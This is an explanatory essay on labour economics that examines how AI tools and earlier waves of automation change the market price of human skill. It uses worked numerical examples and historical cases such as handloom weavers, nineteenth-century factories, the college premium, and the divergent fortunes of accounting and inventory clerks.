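# The economic value of human skill when AI tools make skilled work easier to produce

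## How output per worker can rise while the skill is worth less

The economic value of a skill is what other people will give up to get work that depends on it. Skill is the main thing most adults have to sell, so a technology that changes its value changes how they live. Generative AI tools, which produce text, images, speech or computer code on request, let people with little training do work that once required years of it, and let trained people produce more. Labour economists want to know how this affects the amount and quality of the work, and how it affects the people who used to be the only ones able to do it.

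Output per worker and the value of the worker's skill can move in opposite directions. A tool may double the number of drawings an illustrator finishes in a week, yet the illustrator may earn less than before or find that clients now treat the drawings as the software's work. Economic theory does not guarantee that wages rise with output per worker, though many economists have expected them to. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, call this expectation the "productivity bandwagon."

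### Three meanings of "value"

Part of the confusion is that "value" has several meanings. When people say that AI has made a skill less valuable, they may mean its market price, which is what an hour of the skilled work, or a finished piece of it, earns. They may mean its perceived value, which is what buyers, employers or the public believe the work or the worker is worth, and how much of the result they credit to the person. Or they may mean its benefit to the public, which is whether people get more and better things and feel better off.

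The pay a skill earns, the usefulness of the work it produces, and the admiration it receives can change in different directions. If drawings become cheap, illustrators' pay may fall while small publishers that could never afford pictures start to print them. Readers of those books may admire illustrators as much as ever, or less, or never think about them. Whether the skill is worth less therefore depends on which of the three the speaker means, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

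In the chapter *Of the Origin and Use of Money* in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith distinguished "value in use", the usefulness of a thing, from "value in exchange", its power to buy other things. "Nothing is more useful than water: but it will purchase scarce any thing", he wrote, while a diamond has little use but buys a great deal.

### Why price follows scarcity

Economists in the 1870s resolved Smith's puzzle by looking at the value of the last unit instead of the total. Suppose a household has ten buckets of water a day and uses the first to stay alive and the tenth to rinse the yard. If one bucket spills, the household only has to leave the yard dirty, so a bucket is worth a clean yard to it, however vital water is as a whole. Diamonds are so scarce that the last one sold still goes to somebody who wants it badly. Carl Menger's *Principles of Economics* (1871) gave the general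 rule that a good's value depends on the importance of the satisfactions a person would lose without it, not on the labour that went into making it. By this rule, the ten years someone spends learning a trade hold up the price of their work only as long as the need for that training keeps the trade scarce.

In *Automation, New Work, and Human Expertise* (2024), the labour economist David Autor applies the paradox to work. Expertise here means the ability to do a task that most people cannot do without training. According to Autor, it earns money only if it is scarce and serves a goal that people will pay for. Most card tricks, for example, do not serve such a goal.

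Autor's standard illustration compares air traffic controllers with school crossing guards. Both make quick decisions that keep vehicles from killing people, but Autor and Thompson (2026) give median annual earnings of $137,380 for the controller and $36,370 for the guard in *Expertise*. A Kenan Institute summary of one of Autor's talks adds that the gap does not reflect social value, since people care a great deal about the safety of schoolchildren. The controller earns more because fewer people could do the job. Autor (2024) points out in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that most controllers could work as crossing guards tomorrow, while a guard would need years of education and apprenticeship to become a controller.

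### A worked example: the price of drawings

Suppose 100 self-employed illustrators with no costs each finish 10 drawings a week and sell them for $100 apiece, so each earns $1,000 a week. Then a free tool doubles their output to 20 drawings each. The number of drawings for sale each week rises from 1,000 to 2,000, and the price has to fall until buyers take them all.

How far the price falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. For simplicity, e is assumed to be the same at every price. If the number of illustrators is fixed and each produces twice as much, the price has to be multiplied by 2^(−1/e) for all the work to sell. Each illustrator then sells twice as much at the lower price, so their earnings are multiplied by 2 × 2^(−1/e), or 2^(1−1/e).

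| Situation | Illustrators | Drawings a week | Price | Weekly earnings each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | 1,000 | $100 | $1,000 |
| With the tool, e = 0.5 | 100 | 2,000 | $25 | $500 |
| With the tool, e = 1 | 100 | 2,000 | $50 | $1,000 |
| With the tool, e = 2 | 100 | 2,000 | $70.71 | $1,414 |
| With the tool, e = 2, newcomers | 200 | 4,000 | $50 | $1,000 |
| With the tool, e = 2, more newcomers | 300 | 6,000 | $40.82 | $816 |

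At an elasticity of 0.5, buyers have little use for extra drawings, and earnings halve. The illustrators as a group would be better off if the tool did not exist, but no single illustrator gains by refusing it, because one who does still faces the $25 price and earns $250 from 10 drawings. At an elasticity of 2, buyers respond strongly to a lower price, and earnings rise by 41 per cent.

In the middle case, e = 1, earnings stay the same, but buyers get twice as many drawings for the same $100,000 a week. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical model of firms that automate, assumes that higher output lowers prices in proportion. Total revenue therefore doesn't change, and a measure that adds up dollars understates what buyers gain. Wage and sales figures don't measure consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay.

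The example so far assumes that nobody new enters the trade. But a tool that does the hard part of a drawing also lowers the skill floor, the least skill a person needs to produce work that a buyer will accept, so people who could not have sold a drawing before now can. If the elasticity stays at 2, the favourable case, and the workforce doubles, the price drops to $50 and each illustrator earns the same as before the tool arrived. If the workforce triples, each earns about 18 per cent less than before.

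By most measures this last outcome is a success. Illustrators produce six times as many drawings, three times as many people make a living from the work, and their combined income rises from $100,000 to about $245,000 a week. Newcomers who used to earn $600 elsewhere now earn $816. Only the original 100 illustrators are worse off, even though each now produces twice as much.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, derive the same relation for wages across a whole economy. In their model, pay in an occupation varies with A^(1−1/e) × L^(−1/e), where A is output per worker, L is the number of workers, and e measures how readily buyers switch between the products of different occupations. They call this a "productivity–scarcity race". When e is 2, one per cent more output per worker raises pay by about half a per cent, and one per cent more workers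 lowers it by about half a per cent. The number of newcomers depends on how many people had ability just below the old minimum and on what they could earn elsewhere. Lowering the minimum for a mid-level occupation may bring in many workers, while an occupation that requires very rare ability can become much easier and still admit few.

Autor and Thompson (2026) use the same mechanism in *Beyond Job Displacement* to explain why accounting clerks and inventory clerks had opposite fortunes in the computer era. When a machine takes over the expert tasks in a job, productivity rises and more people qualify for it.

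The example put all the adjustment on pay, but it can fall on jobs instead. James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, takes the wage as given, so when output per worker doubles, the price halves and employment adjusts. A demand elasticity of 2 then doubles the number of jobs, and an elasticity of 0.5 cuts it by 29 per cent. In both versions, pay or employment rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Whether a weak market lowers pay or reduces jobs depends on how easily workers can move in and out of the trade.

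Bessen also explains why the elasticity can change over time, though the table held it constant for convenience. People will pay a lot for their first set of clothes and much less for cloth to make curtains. When a product is too expensive for most potential buyers, a price cut brings in many of them, so demand is elastic. Once most needs are met, a further cut adds little to sales. The same improvement in a tool can therefore raise a trade's earnings in one decade and lower them in a later one.

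Much of the theory rules out the possibility that buyers will stop wanting more of an occupation's work as it gets cheaper. Hosseini and Lichtinger assume an elasticity of demand above 1, as do Autor and Thompson in *Expertise*, who acknowledge that this excludes "immiserating" automation, where demand runs out. In these models, pay suffers only because expertise becomes less scarce. The assumption seems reasonable for software, because people keep finding new uses for it. It seems less safe for work that clients need in a fixed amount, since a company files one set of annual accounts however cheap accounting becomes.

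### What the worker adds to the tool

In the drawings example, people still did the work, but the price of a skill can also fall without newcomers if buyers can get most of the result from the tool alone.

Suppose a buyer scores finished work from 0 to 100. A skilled worker scores 60 without the AI tool and 90 with it. A buyer who uses the tool without the worker gets a result that scores 80. The worker's marginal contribution is the score with the worker minus the score the buyer could get without them. Before the tool existed, the buyer could get nothing without the worker, so the contribution was 60. Now it is 90 minus 80, or 10. The score of the worker's output has risen by half, while their marginal contribution has fallen to a sixth of what it was.

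If the tool is free, a sensible buyer will pay the worker no more than those last 10 points are worth. Nobody will notice them in a birthday card, but they may decide whether a contract holds up in court. If the buyer cannot use anything below 85, the tool alone is worth nothing to them, and the worker's contribution is worth as much as the full 90-point result. The 10 points are worth little only when the tool's unaided work is already good enough to use.

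In the extreme case, the worker adds nothing that the tool lacks. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models workers who are perfect substitutes for AI. In this model, their wage equals the price of the AI that could replace them, so it falls as the AI gets cheaper.

Clients rarely see the three scores, so they may misjudge how much the worker contributed. A client who does not know about the tool may credit the worker with all 90 points, while one who does may overlook the 10 points the worker added. Either mistake can affect what the client offers next time.

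The same distinction applies to a whole economy, as the difference between average and marginal productivity. Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers, and marginal productivity is the output one more worker would add. Employers hire and pay according to marginal productivity. Acemoglu and Johnson explain that the two usually rise and fall together, and in some standard models they must, but automation makes them diverge.

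In a simple model from Autor's 2024 lecture, the wage equals the share of tasks that people still do multiplied by output per worker. If people do 60 per cent of tasks and output per worker is 100, the wage is 60. If machines then take over another 10 per cent of tasks and output per worker rises to 110, the wage falls to half of 110, or 55. Output per worker would have had to reach 120 to keep the wage at 60. Output rises most when the machine is far cheaper than the worker it replaces, so in this model a machine that is only slightly cheaper lowers wages the most.

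### Terms for measuring the change

The skill premium is the extra pay that more skilled or more educated workers receive over less skilled ones. If trained workers earn $30 an hour and untrained workers $20, the premium is 50 per cent. It shrinks if the $30 falls or the $20 rises, so a smaller premium does not necessarily mean that anyone's pay fell.

AI exposure is an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. High exposure doesn't necessarily mean lost jobs, though Autor and Thompson complain that economists habitually read it that way. Two occupations could each lose a quarter of their tasks to automation, and so have the same exposure, while their pay moves in different directions. If the automated tasks were the difficult ones, more people can do the job, and pay stagnates or falls. If they were filing and form-filling, the remaining work is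 harder on average, fewer people qualify, and pay rises. Because exposure doesn't distinguish between these cases, Hosseini and Lichtinger built a separate measure of newly qualified workers.

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. If illustrators' average pay falls from $100 to $90 a day after a tool appears, while photographers' pay rises from $100 to $104, the estimated effect is a loss of $14 a day, because illustrators would presumably have gained the $4 too. The estimate depends on the assumptions that pay in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, and that the tool did not affect photographers' pay. If illustrators who lost work took up photography and pushed photographers' pay down, the $14 estimate understates the loss.

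## Craftsmen, factory workers and graduates: how earlier machines changed the price of skill

Since at least the 1770s, machines have raised the price of some skills and lowered the price of others. Economic historians know most about three episodes: the mechanised workshops of the nineteenth century, the electrified factories and offices of the early twentieth, and the spread of computers after about 1980. Demand for craftsmen fell in the first, while demand for educated workers grew in the other two.

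### The handloom weavers

Inventors mechanised the spinning of cotton into yarn before they mechanised the weaving of yarn into cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours with the machine Samuel Crompton introduced in 1780, and 300 hours by about 1795. Weavers, mostly working at home, still had to turn all this cheap yarn into cloth by hand, so their pay rose sharply. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that from 1793 to 1817 they earned on average 93 per cent more than they would have if their pay had kept its 1770s ratio to a building labourer's.

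High pay also made handloom weavers worth replacing. The power loom that William Horrocks patented in 1802 averaged only 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, against 65 for a good handloom weaver. Allen calculates that, with the help of a new machine for preparing the yarn, it could still compete because handloom weavers had become so expensive. If their pay had stayed at its old ratio to labourers' pay, the loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to break even, a speed builders did not reach until shortly before 1822. Allen finds support in Ulster, where linen weavers earned very little. Manufacturers there kept the handloom through the 1840s, although the power loom needed only minor changes to weave linen. They switched after famine and emigration pushed wages up.

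The table combines Allen's figures for the British cotton industry with the pay series that Acemoglu and Johnson use. Amounts are in old pence (240 to the pound).

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Cloth woven by power | Handloom weaver's weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% | 240d |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% | 99d |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% | 75d (in 1830) |
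| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% | no figure |

Cotton factory workers' wages stayed at about 120d a week from 1806 to 1820, while handloom weavers went from earning twice that to earning less. An 1835 parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income would buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, using a rough average of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Meanwhile, the cotton industry boomed, and Britain's yearly imports of raw cotton rose more than elevenfold between the early 1790s and the early 1830s.

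Much of the early fall in weavers' pay seems to have come from newcomers entering the trade, as in the example of the illustrators, with the power loom causing the later fall. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, as Acemoglu and Johnson point out, and the number of weavers grew by 30 per cent between 1806 and 1820. Weavers had already lost more than half their pay by 1820, when power looms wove only a tenth of the cloth. These dates don't fit very well with Acemoglu and Johnson's view that the power loom caused most of the fall.

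Many weavers stayed in the trade regardless. The historian David Landes thought they were too attached to their independence to accept factory discipline, even for better pay. Acemoglu and Johnson think this may be part of the explanation, but stress that the weavers had few other jobs to go to. Factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820.

### Did machines or managers remove the skill?

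The best-known general account of such losses is Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith, argued that employers break skilled work into simple steps because they can hire lower-paid workers for each step. Dividing the work this way also moves knowledge of the whole job from the worker to the manager, who can then set the pace. On this view, machinery helps employers deskill work, but they do so because of how they organise production for profit. Labour becomes a commodity, and workers become interchangeable because output depends less on who does the job.

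An American survey lets researchers separate the effect of machines from that of reorganisation. In the 1890s Congress ordered the Department of Labor to compare hand and machine production. For each precisely defined product, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade lace shoes, its agents recorded every step of production in a modern factory and by the old hand method. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024), in *De-skilling*, matched 4,398 operations across the two methods and classified the workers by job title. On average, the factory took 17 per cent as long as hand workers for the same operation. Skilled workers' share of the time fell from 44 per cent in hand production to 13 per cent in the factory.

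Factory owners chose which operations to mechanise, so comparing powered with unpowered operations would not show what caused the deskilling. Atack and colleagues instead used the verbs in descriptions of the hand tasks. These help to predict whether a factory used power, because engineers of the time knew how to mechanise only some kinds of action, whatever a particular owner wanted. By this method, powered machinery explains only about 16 per cent of the deskilling. The division of labour, measured by how many of the tasks the average worker performed, explains considerably more. Even in operations that factories still did without power, the skilled share of time fell from 43 to 18 per cent.

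This evidence supports Braverman's view that reorganisation was important, but it cannot show whether employers wanted control or only to make shoes more cheaply. It probably exaggerates the typical loss of skill, because the agents deliberately compared the most advanced factories with the most old-fashioned workshops.

Braverman's thesis fits the workshop better than the economy as a whole. Katz and Margo (2014), in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, used census records to follow American occupations from 1850 to 1910:

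| Share of workers | 1850 | 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing: skilled craftsmen | 39% | 23% |
| Manufacturing: machine operatives and labourers | 58% | 65% |
| Manufacturing: white-collar workers | 3% | 12% |
| Whole economy: skilled craftsmen and other skilled manual workers | 12% | 12% |
| Whole economy: white-collar workers | 7% | 20% |
| Whole economy: farm labourers | 29% | 14% |

Factories hired more low-skilled and high-skilled workers and fewer in between, and a shoemaker in 1910 may have seen the trade disappear. Outside manufacturing, growing cities needed builders, which kept up the demand for craft skills such as carpentry, a trade that was growing in 1910. The least skilled group shrank there because so many people left farm labour.

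### Electricity and the high school

Larger firms needed managers, clerks and sales staff. From the end of the nineteenth century, electric power also removed much of the work of hauling coal and materials, which had employed many labourers in steam-powered plants. Katz and Margo associate electrification with a substantial increase in demand for skills learned at school, even in manual jobs. Few young Americans could attend high school before about 1910, so workers with that schooling were scarce. Goldin and Katz (2007), in *The Race between Education and Technology*, found that pay gaps between more and less educated workers were exceptionally wide at the start of the twentieth century.

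Communities across the country then expanded their high schools. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, reports that Americans born in 1876 averaged 7.3 years of schooling by age 30, and those born in 1951 averaged 13.2. The premiums for high-school education and for white-collar work fell sharply between 1910 and 1960. Employers kept wanting more workers who could do a clerk's arithmetic or read instructions, and no machine had taken over these skills on a large scale. The skills lost much of their premium because many more people had them. Goldin and Katz (2012), in *Long Run Changes in US Wage Structure*, give this growth in supply as the main reason American pay gaps narrowed for most of the century.

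### The race, as an equation

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen had described inequality in 1974 as a race between technology, which increases the demand for skills, and education, which increases their supply. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, call this approach a mainstay of labour economics. Its standard statistical form comes from Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*:

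log(w₁/w₂) = (1/σ) × [D − log(x₁/x₂)]

Here w₁/w₂ is the pay of college graduates divided by the pay of high-school graduates, and x₁/x₂ is the supply of college labour divided by the supply of high-school labour. Katz and Murphy count a worker with some college towards both groups, as 0.29 of a college graduate plus 0.69 of a high-school graduate. D is the relative demand for college labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other. If σ is large, extra graduates find work with only a small fall in their relative pay.

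D is not directly observable, so Katz and Murphy assumed that it grew at a steady rate. Using American data for 1963 to 1987, they estimated:

log(w₁/w₂) = −0.709 × log(x₁/x₂) + 0.033 × years + a constant

The 0.709 is an estimate of 1/σ, so σ is about 1.41. The 0.033 means graduates' relative pay would have risen by about 3.3 per cent a year if their relative supply had stayed the same.

Suppose graduates start out earning 1.5 times as much as high-school graduates, and their relative supply grows by 2 per cent a year. Each year demand adds 0.033 to the log of the pay ratio and supply subtracts 0.709 × 0.02, or about 0.014, so the log rises by 0.019. After ten years the ratio has risen about 21 per cent, to 1.81. If supply instead grows by 4.5 per cent a year, its average over the period, it subtracts 0.032 a year and the ratio barely changes.

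This matches the broad history. The supply of graduates grew slowly in the 1960s, fast in the 1970s and slowly again in the 1980s, while the college premium rose, fell and rose again. But the fit is poor from the late 1970s to the early 1980s, and Katz and Murphy were "somewhat skeptical" of an elasticity estimated from 25 yearly observations that were not independent. The implied path of demand also depends heavily on σ. If σ is 0.5, the same data imply that demand grew fairly steadily. If σ is 4, they imply that demand growth slowed in the 1970s and then accelerated sharply.

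The equation also contains no measure of technology. The 0.033 stands for anything that steadily raised the demand for graduates. Katz and Murphy traced about a third of the increase to the growth of industries and occupations that employed more graduates. Most of the rest happened within industries and occupations, where they found it hard to measure.

### The college premium up to 2025

Americans' average schooling grew much more slowly after the generation born in 1951, rising only about 1.1 years over the next 42 years of births. In slides for the 2025 talk, Katz compares the period after 1980 with the four decades before it. He attributes three-quarters of the change in the premium's path to slower growth in the supply of graduates and a quarter to faster growth in demand. Computers may well have kept demand growing, but on this account the premium rose mainly because the supply of graduates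 stopped keeping pace with demand.

Goldin and Katz found that by 2005 the college premium had returned to its 1915 level. It kept rising until 2015 and has been flat since. Overall wage inequality in the United States also rose from 1980 to around 2015. Katz reports that it narrowed modestly over the following decade, though it remains high by historical standards.

Education now explains less of the growth in wage inequality. *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (Autor, Goldin and Katz, 2020) attributes 75 per cent of the rise between 1980 and 2000 to widening pay gaps between education levels, but only 38 per cent of the rise between 2000 and 2017. Katz's updated estimate for 2000 to 2023 is 33 per cent. Much of the rest comes from widening gaps among graduates, including the very highest earners. The race model also predicts a higher graduate pay premium in the 2020s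 than workers actually received. Katz tentatively lists remote work, AI, tight labour markets and inflation as possible reasons. The premium stopped rising seven years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can hardly have started the change.

### Computers and routine tasks

The usual version of the race model, in which technology simply makes skilled workers more productive relative to everyone else, does not describe computers well. Computers are very good at arithmetic, which was once a valuable office skill, but for decades they could not clean a hotel room. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed an alternative that starts from tasks instead of workers.

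Before machine learning, a programmer had to write down every step a computer followed. Computers could therefore take over routine tasks, those that people could reduce to explicit rules, such as sorting cheques or keeping a ledger. They could not take over abstract tasks, such as deciding whether a business deserves a loan, or manual tasks that require adapting to the surroundings, such as cleaning an office. In a bank, the computer replaces the clerk who sorts cheques. It also makes the loan officer's judgement more useful by providing cheaper and better information, but it barely changes the cleaner's work.

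Many routine jobs were in the middle of the pay range, so the model predicts that employment will shift towards the top and the bottom, which economists call polarisation. Katz and Margo find this pattern in American employment since about 1990 and compare it to the loss of craftsmen from the middle of nineteenth-century manufacturing. Factories replaced manual craft skills and computers replaced much clerical work, but in both cases some skilled workers lost tasks to machines while others became more valuable.

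### Was it technology at all?

The main objection to blaming computers for rising wage inequality is the timing, as David Card and John DiNardo argued in *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality* (2002). American wage inequality rose steeply in the early 1980s and then largely stabilised in the 1990s, although computers kept improving and spreading. If computers were the cause, inequality should have kept rising.

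Changes in labour-market institutions fit the early 1980s better. The federal minimum wage stayed at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose, so its real value fell, and unions lost members. The minimum wage and unions had both held up pay at the lower end. For this reason, Katz and Autor include institutions alongside supply and demand in *Changes in the Wage Structure and Earnings Inequality* (1999), and note that institutions may also standardise wages across workers in the same job. Trade is another possible cause, but Katz and Murphy calculated that it had little effect on the demand for different groups of workers until the large American trade deficits of the 1980s.

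Defenders of the technological explanation point to employers' hiring. When graduates' wages rise, a firm whose technology hasn't changed should hire fewer of them relative to other workers. Katz cites evidence that the share of skilled workers instead rose within industries and even within individual plants, and rose more where firms invested in computers and research. A falling minimum wage does not explain why a firm would want more graduates at higher wages. Katz also cites a study of the arrival of broadband internet in Norway as more direct evidence.

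The timing objection still has some force. Katz's own estimates show demand for graduates growing faster in the 1980s, then more slowly in the 1990s and 2000s, just as computers became universal. A 2024 paper by Vogel, which Katz cites, finds that this slowdown is smaller when the race model includes the minimum wage. Most plausibly, technology and schooling explain the long trend in the premium, while institutions explain a good part of the sudden jump in the early 1980s, especially among low-paid workers.

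### The pay of routine workers

Neither theory fully explains pay within particular occupations. Employment in largely routine occupations shrank across industrialised countries over four decades, as the task model predicts. If demand for this work was falling, pay should generally have fallen too, but Autor and Thompson cite six studies, published between 2013 and 2024, as evidence that it did not fall consistently.

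The race model groups workers by education, so it cannot explain why pay would diverge between two occupations with similarly educated workers. The task model, like Autor's simple wage formula, allows pay to rise or fall, but it doesn't explain why pay rose in some occupations and fell in others that lost similar amounts of routine work. Autor and Thompson's distinction between difficult and easy tasks is meant to explain that difference.

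## Accounting clerks and inventory clerks, 1980 to 2018

In 1980 the United States had 1.62 million accounting clerks, who recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. It also had about 540,000 inventory clerks, who counted stock, checked it against specifications and worked out prices. Over the next four decades computers took over much of the routine work in both jobs. Autor and Thompson compare what happened to them, with pay adjusted for inflation:

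| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, employment | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Accounting clerks, average hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, employment | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, average hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Inventory clerks earned 9 per cent more than accounting clerks in 1980 and about a third less in 2018. Over the same period, employment in other occupations grew by 49 per cent and hourly pay by 20 per cent, according to slides for a 2026 lecture on Autor and Thompson's work. Neither kind of clerk simply followed this wider trend, and the older theories do not explain why the two diverged.

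### Which tasks the machine takes

Autor and Thompson rank tasks by the expertise they require. A person can do every task up to their own level of expertise, but none above it. The lowest-ranked tasks are generic ones, such as greeting customers or boxing light goods, which almost any adult can do without training.

An occupation is a bundle of these tasks, and each worker has to do every task that machines have not taken over. Somebody who cannot do one of them produces nothing of use, so the hardest remaining task sets the minimum skill for the job. Autor and Thompson do not model why employers bundle tasks, but they give the example of travel expenses. Professionals file their own claims, although cheaper staff could do the typing, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for.

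Once a machine can do a task, no occupation needs people who can do it. The effect on an occupation depends on how hard that task was compared with the occupation's other tasks. Basic bookkeeping was among the accounting clerk's easier tasks, and automating it left mostly problem-solving that took specialised knowledge. For inventory clerks, the calculations and stock records were the hard part, and once these were automated, the remaining work was counting, stocking and weighing.

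### A job with four tasks

Suppose a town has 100 workers, and its garages employ service advisers who greet customers, record repairs, order parts and diagnose faults. Each task takes a quarter of the week. All 100 can greet customers, 80 can record repairs, 50 can order the right parts and 20 can diagnose faults. Only those 20 can do the whole job, and they earn $1,000 a week. Everyone else earns $700 elsewhere. The elasticity of demand is 2, as in the favourable case for the illustrators.

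A free machine now takes over one task, which gives each adviser time to handle a third more repairs. If the machine diagnoses faults, ordering parts becomes the hardest task and 50 people qualify. There are then 2.5 times as many advisers, so pay falls to $1,000 × (4/3)^(1/2) × 2.5^(−1/2), or about $730. If the machine records repairs instead, advisers still have to diagnose faults, so nobody new qualifies and pay rises to $1,000 × (4/3)^(1/2), or about $1,155.

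| Task the machine takes | Hardest remaining task | Advisers | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Diagnosing faults | 20 | $1,000 |
| Recording repairs | Diagnosing faults | 20 | $1,155 |
| Ordering parts | Diagnosing faults | 20 | $1,155 |
| Diagnosing faults | Ordering parts | 50 | $730 |

A quarter of the job is exposed to the machine in every case. When the machine diagnoses faults, 30 newcomers each gain $30 a week and the original 20 advisers each lose $270.

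Pay and employment move in opposite directions because the machine has changed the supply of qualified workers. A fall in demand for advisers would lower both pay and employment, whereas a larger supply of people who can do the job lowers pay and raises employment.

The number of advisers does not fall when the machine records repairs. Likewise, in Autor and Thompson's formal model, the number of workers in a job that keeps its hard tasks stays constant, and falls only relative to jobs that have opened up to newcomers. But the United States lost half a million accounting clerks, so the model cannot be the whole explanation. Employers may also have added harder tasks that some of the old clerks could not do, raising the minimum skill required, or they may have needed fewer clerks.

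In the full model, automation starts with the easier tasks that require training and moves on to harder ones. An occupation's pay rises as machines take over its supporting work, then drops suddenly to the pay of generic work when they take over its hardest task. If the model is right, years of rising pay don't show that a skill is safe. Each step of automation raises total output but leaves someone worse off.

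### Expertise measured by vocabulary

To test the model, Autor and Thompson had to measure how much expertise each job required at the start and end of the period. They scored task descriptions from two US Department of Labor sources, the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and the 2018 O*NET database, using only the words in them. Specialists develop words for things they discuss often and outsiders rarely mention. For example, economists can say "elasticity" to each other but have to explain it to most other people.

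A word scores as expert if it is both rare and confined to a few subjects. "Elasticity" qualifies, but "pernicious" does not because, though rare, it appears in writing on law, medicine, literature and many other subjects. The scores come from a guide to word frequency in about 60,000 samples of American school and college reading, in which "luminance" is almost 1,000 times rarer than "color". A task's score is the average for its words, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks. Autor and Thompson express both scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely occupations differ, with zero for the average occupation in 1980.

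The method produces some odd results. In the lecture slides, "makes beds" scores −10.9, which seems reasonable, but singing a cappella scores 11.3 and monitoring the arrival and departure of aircraft scores only 4.2. Managers' tasks look easy because the descriptions use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". "Mop" is rare enough in print to look like a specialist's word, so Autor and Thompson adjusted the scores with a list of words that nine- and ten-year-olds know.

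Even so, an occupation that scored one standard deviation above another paid about 18 per cent more in 1980 and 36 per cent more in 2018. Among occupations whose workers had similar education, the difference was about 14 per cent in 1980 and 18 per cent in 2018.

The two sources almost never describe a task in the same words. Autor and Thompson therefore used text embeddings, which turn each description into a list of numbers (here 1,536) so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. They checked 600 proposed matches by hand to decide how close two descriptions had to be to count as the same task. They counted a 1977 task with no close match in 2018 as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 as added. File clerks, for example, stopped operating keypunch machines and started entering data into computers. Proofreaders stopped placing the proof and the original side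 by side on a reading board. That task had a very low expertise score, so removing it raised the average expertise of their tasks.

These lists show that a task is no longer part of an occupation, but not who or what does it now. A computer may have taken it over, or the employer may have given it to other staff.

### Pay and employment in 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson then related these changes to pay and employment in 303 occupations that together cover American civilian employment. Their main estimates, which also allow for differences between 12 broad occupational groups, are:

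change in log pay = 0.175 × change in expertise + 0.334 × change in number of tasks

change in log employment = −0.510 × change in expertise + 1.430 × change in number of tasks

Expertise is measured in standard deviations and the number of tasks as a proportion, and all changes are per decade. Suppose an occupation's expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations per decade from 1980 to 2018, relative to an otherwise similar occupation. The estimates imply that by 2018 its pay would be about 7 per cent higher than the other occupation's, and its employment about 18 per cent lower.

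An occupation with 10 per cent more tasks has about 3 per cent higher pay and about 15 per cent more jobs. Additional tasks act like a rise in demand for the occupation's work, while a higher level of expertise restricts the supply of workers. Changes in the number of tasks and in the level of expertise are almost uncorrelated across occupations, which makes it easier to estimate their effects separately.

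When Autor and Thompson look at removed and added tasks separately, they still find that pay rose, relative to other occupations, both where easy tasks were removed and where hard tasks were added. The employment result comes mostly from the removed tasks. The estimate for added tasks is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

By itself, expertise explains only about 3.5 per cent of the variation in pay changes across American occupations and 2.3 per cent of the variation in employment changes. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks are unusually clear cases. Knowing which tasks a machine will take over would not give a reliable forecast for any one job.

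Average pay for accounting clerks can also rise without anybody getting a raise, if the less skilled clerks leave. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this effect from changes in what the same kind of worker earns. Both seem to contribute, but their data are too imprecise to measure how much each does. Part of the $5.10 increase for accounting clerks may therefore have come from less skilled clerks leaving the job by 2018.

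The model ranks expertise on a single scale, which leaves out a related difference between workers. In Freund and Mann's *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, people have separate skills for separate tasks, and the tasks that remain after automation become more important. A bookkeeper who was quick with figures but poor at sorting out disputed invoices could lose from the same change that raised the occupation's average pay.

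### A test using routine tasks

These correlations could have other causes. For instance, a firm that moves into a more complicated business may both give its clerks harder tasks and pay them more. Autor and Thompson therefore tried to isolate the changes that computers were likely to cause. They had a language model, GPT-4.1, classify tasks as routine, abstract or manual, and they agreed with it on 89 of the 100 tasks they checked. Routine tasks made up half of all tasks in 1977 and two-thirds of the tasks that later disappeared.

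For each occupation, they calculated how its average expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks. Accounting clerks are more comparable to payroll clerks than to inventory clerks, because accounting clerks were at the 28th percentile of pay in 1980 and payroll clerks were at the 33rd. Without routine tasks, accounting clerks' average expertise would have risen by about two standard deviations, and payroll clerks' would have fallen by about as much.

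Relative pay rose in occupations with a predicted gain in expertise and fell in those with a predicted loss. This helps explain the uneven pay of routine workers, because routine tasks were the expert part of some jobs and a distraction from the expert part of others.

The effect on employment was close to zero in the full sample. It became large and negative, as the model predicts, only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations in which employment had collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and lathe and milling machine operators. They point out that the model assumes every job keeps some tasks that machines cannot do, and that these four do not fit that assumption. But a test of automation's effect on employment is somewhat less convincing if it leaves out jobs that automation helped eliminate.

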